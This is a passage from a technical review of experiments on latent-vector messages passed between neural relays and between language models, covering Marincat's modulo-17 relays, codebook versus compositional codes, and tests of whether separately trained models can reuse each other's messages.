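The nine unsuccessful global relays got 87 to 99 percent of single operations right in new wording and answered every two-step training sequence correctly. They had memorised whole sequences, but they couldn't combine the operations in a new order. A restricted relay can't memorise whole sequences this way, because no single cell receives the whole problem. When Marincat cut the messages, the accuracy of all ten restricted relays fell to exactly 1 in 17.

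The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding information. A restricted cell is shown only the operation it must apply, whereas a global cell is shown all of them, with the same weights as its neighbours and no marker for its place in the sequence. The global cell may therefore fail because it has no way to identify which operation to apply. Marincat acknowledges this and proposes adding such a marker. Switching the two viewing conditions after training doesn't settle the question, because every relay that Marincat retested this way dropped to about chance, including restricted relays whose cells were now shown everything.

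The study also narrowly failed its preregistered test, which required the restricted relays to reach a median accuracy of 0.70 on three steps. They reached 0.6988, a shortfall of about five of the 4,080 answers that each relay gave, and they comfortably met all the criteria on the advantage over global relays. A more serious limitation is that the ten pairs share only five sets of initial weights. In an earlier group of ten restricted relays, training had also badly damaged the model's ability to predict ordinary text, so the cells are specialized for this task.

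### Replacing the running value

This example shows how Marincat tested what the messages contain. The relay starts at 4 and applies 3x + 2, then x + 5, then 2x. In the last column, the experimenter replaces cell 2's message with a message for 0 taken from another problem.

| Cell | Line it reads | Value sent | Value sent after the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start at 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3x + 2 | 14 | 0 (replaced) |
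| 3 | x + 5 | 19 − 17 = 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 2x | 4 | 10 |

The normal answer equals the starting value, 4, so a relay that only copied that value would also be right. The replacement reveals the copying, because such a relay would then answer 0 instead of 10.

The same example shows how a relay could succeed on a held-out sequence without chaining. The three operations combine to give 6x + 14, but so does applying 3x + 2, then 2x, then x + 10. If that second sequence was in the training data, a relay could have memorised the overall function. This was possible for 47 of the 60 held-out three-step sequences, but memorised functions explain little of the result. On the other 13 sequences, whose overall function never occurred in training, the restricted relays that Marincat could still analyse scored 0.55 to 0.91, with a median advantage of 0.558.

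Marincat examined the messages of six restricted relays, chosen to cover the range of performance, and of the successful global one:

| Replacement message | Result that counts | Six restricted relays | Successful global relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same running value, different problem | Answer unchanged | 0.94–1.00 | 0.12–0.25 |
| Different running value | Predicted new answer | 0.74–1.00 | 0.15–0.26 |

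The restricted relays scored at most 0.11 when a message was deleted or replaced with noise. These figures cover only problems that a relay had originally solved, which was between 96 and 160 of the 180 tested for each restricted relay. They therefore describe how the relays succeed but don't explain their errors.

In the restricted relays, a message for 14 works about equally well whichever operations produced the 14. The global relay depended just as much on its messages and scored higher than its restricted partner on three-step problems (0.843 to 0.692), but a message for 14 from one problem usually failed in another. Its messages must also depend on other features of the problem. This is only one relay, but it shows that chaining doesn't require interchangeable messages.

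### A codebook of seventeen values

The restricted relays chain operations in new orders, which is a compositional ability, but their messages behave like a codebook with 17 entries. A receiving cell identifies which value arrived, reads an operation from its own line, and applies it. With 12 operations and 17 values, a relay can handle 12³ × 17 = 29,376 different three-step problems, though each message only has to represent one of the 17 values.

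The message for 14 doesn't have to share any part with the message for 13, and adding 5 doesn't have to change every message in the same way. The messages might have this kind of structure, but the replacements don't test for it. They show only which differences between messages affect the answer, so the vectors could also contain information that the receivers ignore.

The training may have favoured a codebook. During the first half, an auxiliary classifier also received the messages, which could have encouraged vectors that are easy to sort into classes. The global relays were trained with the same classifier, so it doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

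A codebook can also support chains of facts, because the same entries for people and places can be used at every hop. Even a hidden state that supports many operations can be a codebook entry. In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose the operations only after a model had formed its hidden state, and included unseen sequences of two and three steps. A single code shared by all operations described the model's responses more compactly than separate codes did, but that code could still be a codebook with one entry per state.

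A chain can test the code as well as the receivers only if the running result has parts. Suppose each message conveys two values between 0 and 16, and each operation changes one of them. A codebook then needs 289 entries, while a compositional code needs only 34 parts. The researcher can keep some pairs of values out of every training problem, including the intermediate steps, and then check whether the relay can pass them on. Even if it can, the cells learned the code together, with shared weights, so a relay trained separately might not be able to read it.

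## Testing reuse by new receivers and for new operations

Whether others can use a code is a separate question from how the code is built. Two networks that learn a code together can settle on any convention that works for them. They might develop a perfectly regular code for coloured shapes that a third network, trained separately on the same task, cannot read because its vectors for colours and shapes point in other directions. A codebook can also have many users, as when a whole fleet of ships shares one.

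New operations also matter because a sender that is given the receiver's question in advance may send only the answer. A message that still works for a question chosen later has to represent the item itself.

### Changing one element at a time

1. Freeze the sender and collect messages whose content is known.
2. Check that the original receiver can use a message taken from a different example. This is the self-swap for this test.
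3. Replace only the receiver. Try the messages unchanged, then try maps of increasing flexibility, fitting them on some contents and testing them on others.
4. Return to the original receiver and change only the task, for example by rewording the problems.
5. Change only the operation that the receiver has to apply, ideally after the sender has produced its message.
6. If something fails, give each stage a correct input and find the one that produces a wrong output.

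Kaszyński's experiment paired a frozen sender with a new receiver and a new question, so it changed two of these elements at once. The new receiver also trained on the sender's messages, so its success showed that it could learn the code, not that another network already shared it.

Without the maps in step 3, reuse will almost certainly fail. In a pilot study for *LatBridge*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the sender in an Interlat-based system but kept the receiver and the trained connection. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the receiver, accuracy on maths problems fell from 12.0 to 0.67 percent, close to the 0.5 percent achieved without any message. The connection was evidently specific to the old sender. But because nothing translated the new sender's vectors, the two senders' latent spaces could still have been alike.

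### Exchanging messages between six relays

*Portable Semantics, Private Dialects* (Marincat, 2026) reports the fullest version of step 3, which used six of the restricted relays from the modulo-17 experiment. All six contain the same frozen base model, so they differ only in the adapter and in the small projections that read and write messages. In each of two pairs, the two relays started from the same initial weights but saw the training data in different orders. All other pairings had different initial weights.

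For each of the 30 one-way pairings, Marincat put one relay's message into another and checked whether the receiver continued from the value the message stood for. The main maps used nine of the 17 values and two of the four message positions in the relay. The test covered the other eight values and two positions. A pairing passed only if accuracy reached 90 percent in every condition. Each relay read its own messages perfectly.

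One pair with the same initial weights exchanged messages perfectly in both directions without any map. The other narrowly failed in one direction, scoring 87.5 percent in its worst condition, and failed more clearly in the other, scoring 75 percent. In the first position, a relay always sends the same message for a given value, so a score of 87.5 percent there means the receiver misread one value out of eight.

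All 26 pairings with different initial weights failed. Chance is 0.059:

| Map | Mean accuracy on held-out values | Range |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.041 | 0.000–0.250 |
| Rotation | 0.356 | 0.025–0.700 |
| Linear map with a shift | 0.199 | 0.000–0.425 |
| Small neural network | 0.103 | 0.000–0.325 |

The rotations did much better on the nine fitted values, averaging 0.998 even at positions not used in the fitting. Marincat describes the codes as dialects whose coordinates depend on the initial weights. That seems plausible, but only two sets of initial weights had two relays each.

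A later comparison shows why the receiver's own baseline matters. Marincat gave three global relays the marker proposed in the earlier study, which tells each cell which line is its own. Only one of them learned to solve new three-step problems well. At the last handoff between cells, a restricted relay with the same initial weights followed the value in this marked relay's messages 65 percent of the time, while the marked relay followed the value in the restricted relay's messages 27.5 percent of the time. But the marked relay followed its own messages from other problems only 42.5 percent of the time. Each relay therefore followed the other's messages about 65 percent as often as it followed its own. At the two earlier handoffs, the exchange hardly worked.

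### What nine values can show

The relays may still share structure despite the 26 failures, because nine values constrain a rotation very little. Nine vectors span at most eight directions once their mean is subtracted, whereas a message contains 2 × 896 = 1,792 numbers. Messages for the same value may also vary in other directions, but this variation doesn't necessarily help locate the other values. The Procrustes formula allows any rotation outside the directions that the fitting data cover.

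The extreme case is a codebook in which each value v has its own vector e_v of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Let m be the mean of the nine fitted vectors. For a held-out value w and any two fitted values u and u′,

(e_w − m) · (e_u − e_u′) = 0 − (1/9 − 1/9) = 0.

The held-out message therefore has no component along the eight directions the map learned. Even if two relays were exact rotated copies of each other, a rotation fitted on nine values would still send the other eight to arbitrary places. Fitting on 16 values would not help with the seventeenth, because it would still be at right angles to all the fitted directions.

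The same geometry makes the score of 0.998 less impressive. A rotation can match any nine equally spaced points to any other nine with the same spacing, so it can succeed on the fitted values even if the two sets have no deeper resemblance. The score does show that each relay uses much the same code at every position.

The failure on held-out values counts against a simple layout shared by both relays, and it fits a codebook with mostly separate entries. If all 17 messages lay on a circle in both relays, in the same order and spacing, nine of them would fix the rotation within that plane and the other eight would arrive correctly. The same is true of any shared layout whose directions the nine values already span. But the mean of 0.356 is six times chance, so the held-out values probably share some directions with the fitted ones. The linear map may have done worse because ridge regression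 shrinks directions the fitted values don't cover towards zero, which moves held-out messages towards the average.

In *Plato's Key*, Cheng and colleagues had thousands of facts for each rotation, and new subjects often arrived correctly. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, measured how much the number of examples matters. They connected OLMo-2-7B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, to a space shared by four other models. With 3,000 matched text positions, a search for the same text in another model's vectors succeeded 88 to 89 percent of the time. With 10,000 positions, it succeeded 99.6 percent of the time, and further examples added almost nothing. (The smallest run also used smaller training batches, so the number of examples may not explain the whole difference.)

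Marincat's relays could provide a similar curve. A researcher could fit rotations on 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 values and test each rotation on the remaining values. Accuracy would rise if the values shared directions and stay near chance if every value had its own direction. Marincat has released the trained relays, so the test would need no new training. Relays that handle hundreds of values would give a clearer answer, though.

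### Locating the stage that fails

Marincat had already tested the relays on new operations in an appendix to the first study. The 12 new operations still had the form ax + b, but none was identical to an old one and the descriptions used new wording. Without further training, all the relays scored at about chance on sequences of these operations. Testing each stage separately gave these results for the six restricted relays, including a check of the first stage from Marincat's second study:

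| Stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Read a reworded starting value and send it | 1.000 |
| Pass a value on in the new setting | 1.000 |
| Apply one new operation | 0.051–0.086 |
| Turn the last message into an answer | 1.000 |

The relays failed because their cells had never learned to apply the operations in the new instructions. Even a good message can't make up for that, so the failure is not evidence against the code. The perfect score for passing values on was also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the cells passed them on in a way they had already learned. The successful global relay scored only 0.110 on this stage.

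A better test is to freeze the code and let the receivers learn the operations. Marincat froze the parts of two restricted relays that read and write messages, and trained only the adapter. Within 5,000 updates, both relays solved 66 to 69 percent of new three-step problems, and their accuracy fell to chance when the messages were cut. The old code could therefore be used for new operations, though a codebook of 17 values is also enough for this.

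### When an inherited code gets in the way

Marincat also tested whether reusing a code saves training time. In the same two restricted relays, it compared keeping the trained message parts with replacing them with fresh ones. Everything could adapt in both cases. Across two streams of training data per relay, keeping the old parts changed final accuracy by between −4.2 and +2.5 percentage points. With only 17 values to represent, a new code takes little training to learn, so reusing the old one can't save much time on this task.

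The successful global relay, whose messages also depended on the problem they came from, did much worse with its old code. Marincat trained three versions of it on the new operations for 5,000 updates, all starting from the same trained adapter:

| Parts that read and write messages | Three-step accuracy |
|---|---|
| Inherited and frozen | 0.065 |
| Inherited and trainable | 0.169 |
| Fresh and trainable | 0.857 |

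Earlier training that makes later learning worse is called negative transfer. The adapter was able to learn the new operations, since it did so with fresh message parts. It did worse with the inherited parts even when training could change them, so the old code seems to have been a bad starting point for training as well as a bad fit for the new operations.

This result comes from one relay, one stream of training data and one training length. The experiment also switched the relay from the global view to the restricted one, and its old message parts may have been unsuited to that view regardless of the operations. Training the relay on the new operations with all lines still visible would separate the effect of the new operations from that of the restricted view.

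### Channels trained for one task

A diffusion language model starts from a masked text and revises all of it repeatedly, where most language models write one token after another. Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, trained a channel through which two copies of such a model exchange four vectors of 128 numbers while they revise. In one task, the first copy knows which of ten slots is wanted and the second has the table of codes. In another, each copy has one of the two facts needed to answer a science question. For the 7-billion-parameter Dream model, accuracy was:

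| Task | Right message | No message | Message from another example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code table | 100.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Science questions | 80.8% | 72.6% | 46.8% |

When Gazzaev and colleagues changed an entry in the table, the first copy's answer changed to match every time, which shows that the content of the exchange matters. Timing also mattered. A single exchange just before the answer raised accuracy on the science questions to 87.8 percent but gave only 10.8 percent on the code table, because the second copy has to receive the request before it can look up the code.

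Yet when Gazzaev and colleagues tried the trained channel on different tasks without retraining, they detected no benefit. They give no figures, so the test's sensitivity is hard to judge. The training is a likely explanation. For Dream, a classifier first taught the sender's side to preserve the requested slot, the code or the answer's label, depending on the task. A message that means "option C" doesn't help find a code in a table. A researcher could test whether the sender or the receiver is responsible by freezing the sender's side and retraining only the receiver's side on the new task.

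*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports more success across tasks. The sender, Qwen3-8B, drafts an answer, and a small trained connection lets a frozen Qwen2.5-0.5B use the cached vectors from that draft as a message. The last stage of training combined science questions with some practice at reproducing text from general conversations. On a general knowledge benchmark, the receiver scored 78.0 percent with the message for the question being asked, 36.4 percent with a message for another question, and 37.5 percent with no message.

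Much of this may come from the receiver reading off the sender's answer, since the sender alone scored 75.0 percent. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B as sender, Wu and colleagues also trained a version that sent the vectors for the question instead of those for the draft, and getting the right message then raised the score by only 0.09 points. Picking the sender's answer from a list is also the same operation on every multiple-choice benchmark. HotpotQA was a harder test because they split the evidence between the two models. The receiver answered 42.5 percent of those questions correctly, against 32.3 percent for the receiver alone and 35.2 percent for the sender alone, so it must sometimes have combined the message with its own evidence. This is good evidence of reuse for new tasks, but each pair of models needed its own trained connection.

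### Interfaces meant for general use

*StateBridge* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes an interface that needs no training. It takes the sender's last-layer hidden states for the final 64 tokens of a message, rotates them towards the input vectors of the same tokens, and places the result before the receiver's prompt. In tests on four models, it was the best or joint best method in 22 of 26 combinations of model and benchmark.

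In every run, however, the sender and receiver were copies of one model. The results therefore show that the recipe works for several models, not that separately trained models share a code. When Peng and colleagues replaced the message with noise, Qwen3-4B's average score fell from 82.4 to 48.8 percent. A single copy working alone scored 71.6 percent, so most of the drop came from harm done by the noise rather than from losing the message. They included no mismatched-message control. In a case study of one medical question, the receiver restated parts of the sender's plan that were missing from the last 16 tokens, although a model that knows medicine might have guessed some of them.

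Before rotating, StateBridge whitens both sets of 64 vectors. Because 64 is far fewer than the space's 2,560 dimensions, whitening makes the vectors in each set almost equally far apart, provided that the tokens are all different. A rotation can then match the two sets almost exactly, and undoing the whitening nearly recovers the tokens' ordinary input vectors. Repeated tokens and a small stabilising constant make the match less exact, but the receiver may still get something close to the last 64 tokens as text. Sending exactly those tokens as text would be a useful control.

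Kim and colleagues make a stronger case for a general interface, because their models come from different developers. Each model gets one pair of adapters, one for writing to a shared space and one for reading from it. They trained the space on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, froze it, and then added OLMo-2-7B by training only OLMo's adapters on ordinary text. They tested whether tools built without OLMo would work on its hidden states:

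- **Probes:** Decoders for nine properties, such as toxicity and refusal, scored 0.959 on OLMo and 0.966 on the original four models, where 0.5 is guessing.
- **Sparse features:** The 32 most active features for a text overlapped as much between OLMo and the other models as among the original four (about 0.60, compared with 0.001 by chance).
- **A text interpreter:** A tool that describes Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states in words also worked on translated ones. A classifier identified the kind of text from these descriptions 84.9 percent of the time for OLMo and 95.3 percent for Qwen2.5-7B itself.

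Testing the stages separately helped explain one failure. The classifier recognised only 6 percent of OLMo's sentiment texts from the interpreter's descriptions, but the sentiment probe worked well in the shared space. The sentiment information had therefore reached the shared space, so the problem arose later, either when the interface translated it for Qwen or when the interpreter described it.

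Kim and colleagues also put translated hidden states into other models' middle layers. The receiving model predicted the same next word as it normally would 72 to 88 percent of the time, whereas two models running separately agreed 59 to 67 percent of the time. But the receiver had read the same text as the source model, and the experiment replaced only its state at the last position. The high match rate therefore shows that the translated state did little to disrupt the prediction. Testing whether the receiver uses the state's content would require swapping in a state from a different text.

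The interface also doesn't work for every model. Of nine candidate models compared with Llama, five failed an initial screening, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. A linear map fitted on 40,000 positions found the right match for less than 5 percent of states in those five models, compared with over 98 percent in the four that passed. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain such a large gap, though another layer or a different kind of map might have worked better. All the tools tested on the shared space read or describe what is already there. A codebook that places similar texts near each other could pass those tests, since none involves building a new combination, negating a statement or exchanging two roles.

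Developers can instead train networks to be compatible. In *Neural Interoperability Protocols*, Bagheri (2026) publishes a specification of what messages should mean and trains each network to meet it. In one version, a fixed public decoder must be able to read the intended meaning from every message. Small transformers trained separately in this way could use each other's messages without any map fitted to the pair, and so could networks trained later. Networks that were equally good at their own task did not necessarily have this ability. Some receivers also completed calculations that needed information the sender lacked when it produced the message, so the sender could not have sent the answer. These networks shared a code because Bagheri specified its meaning in advance, whereas language models trained in the ordinary way are not trained to meet such a specification.
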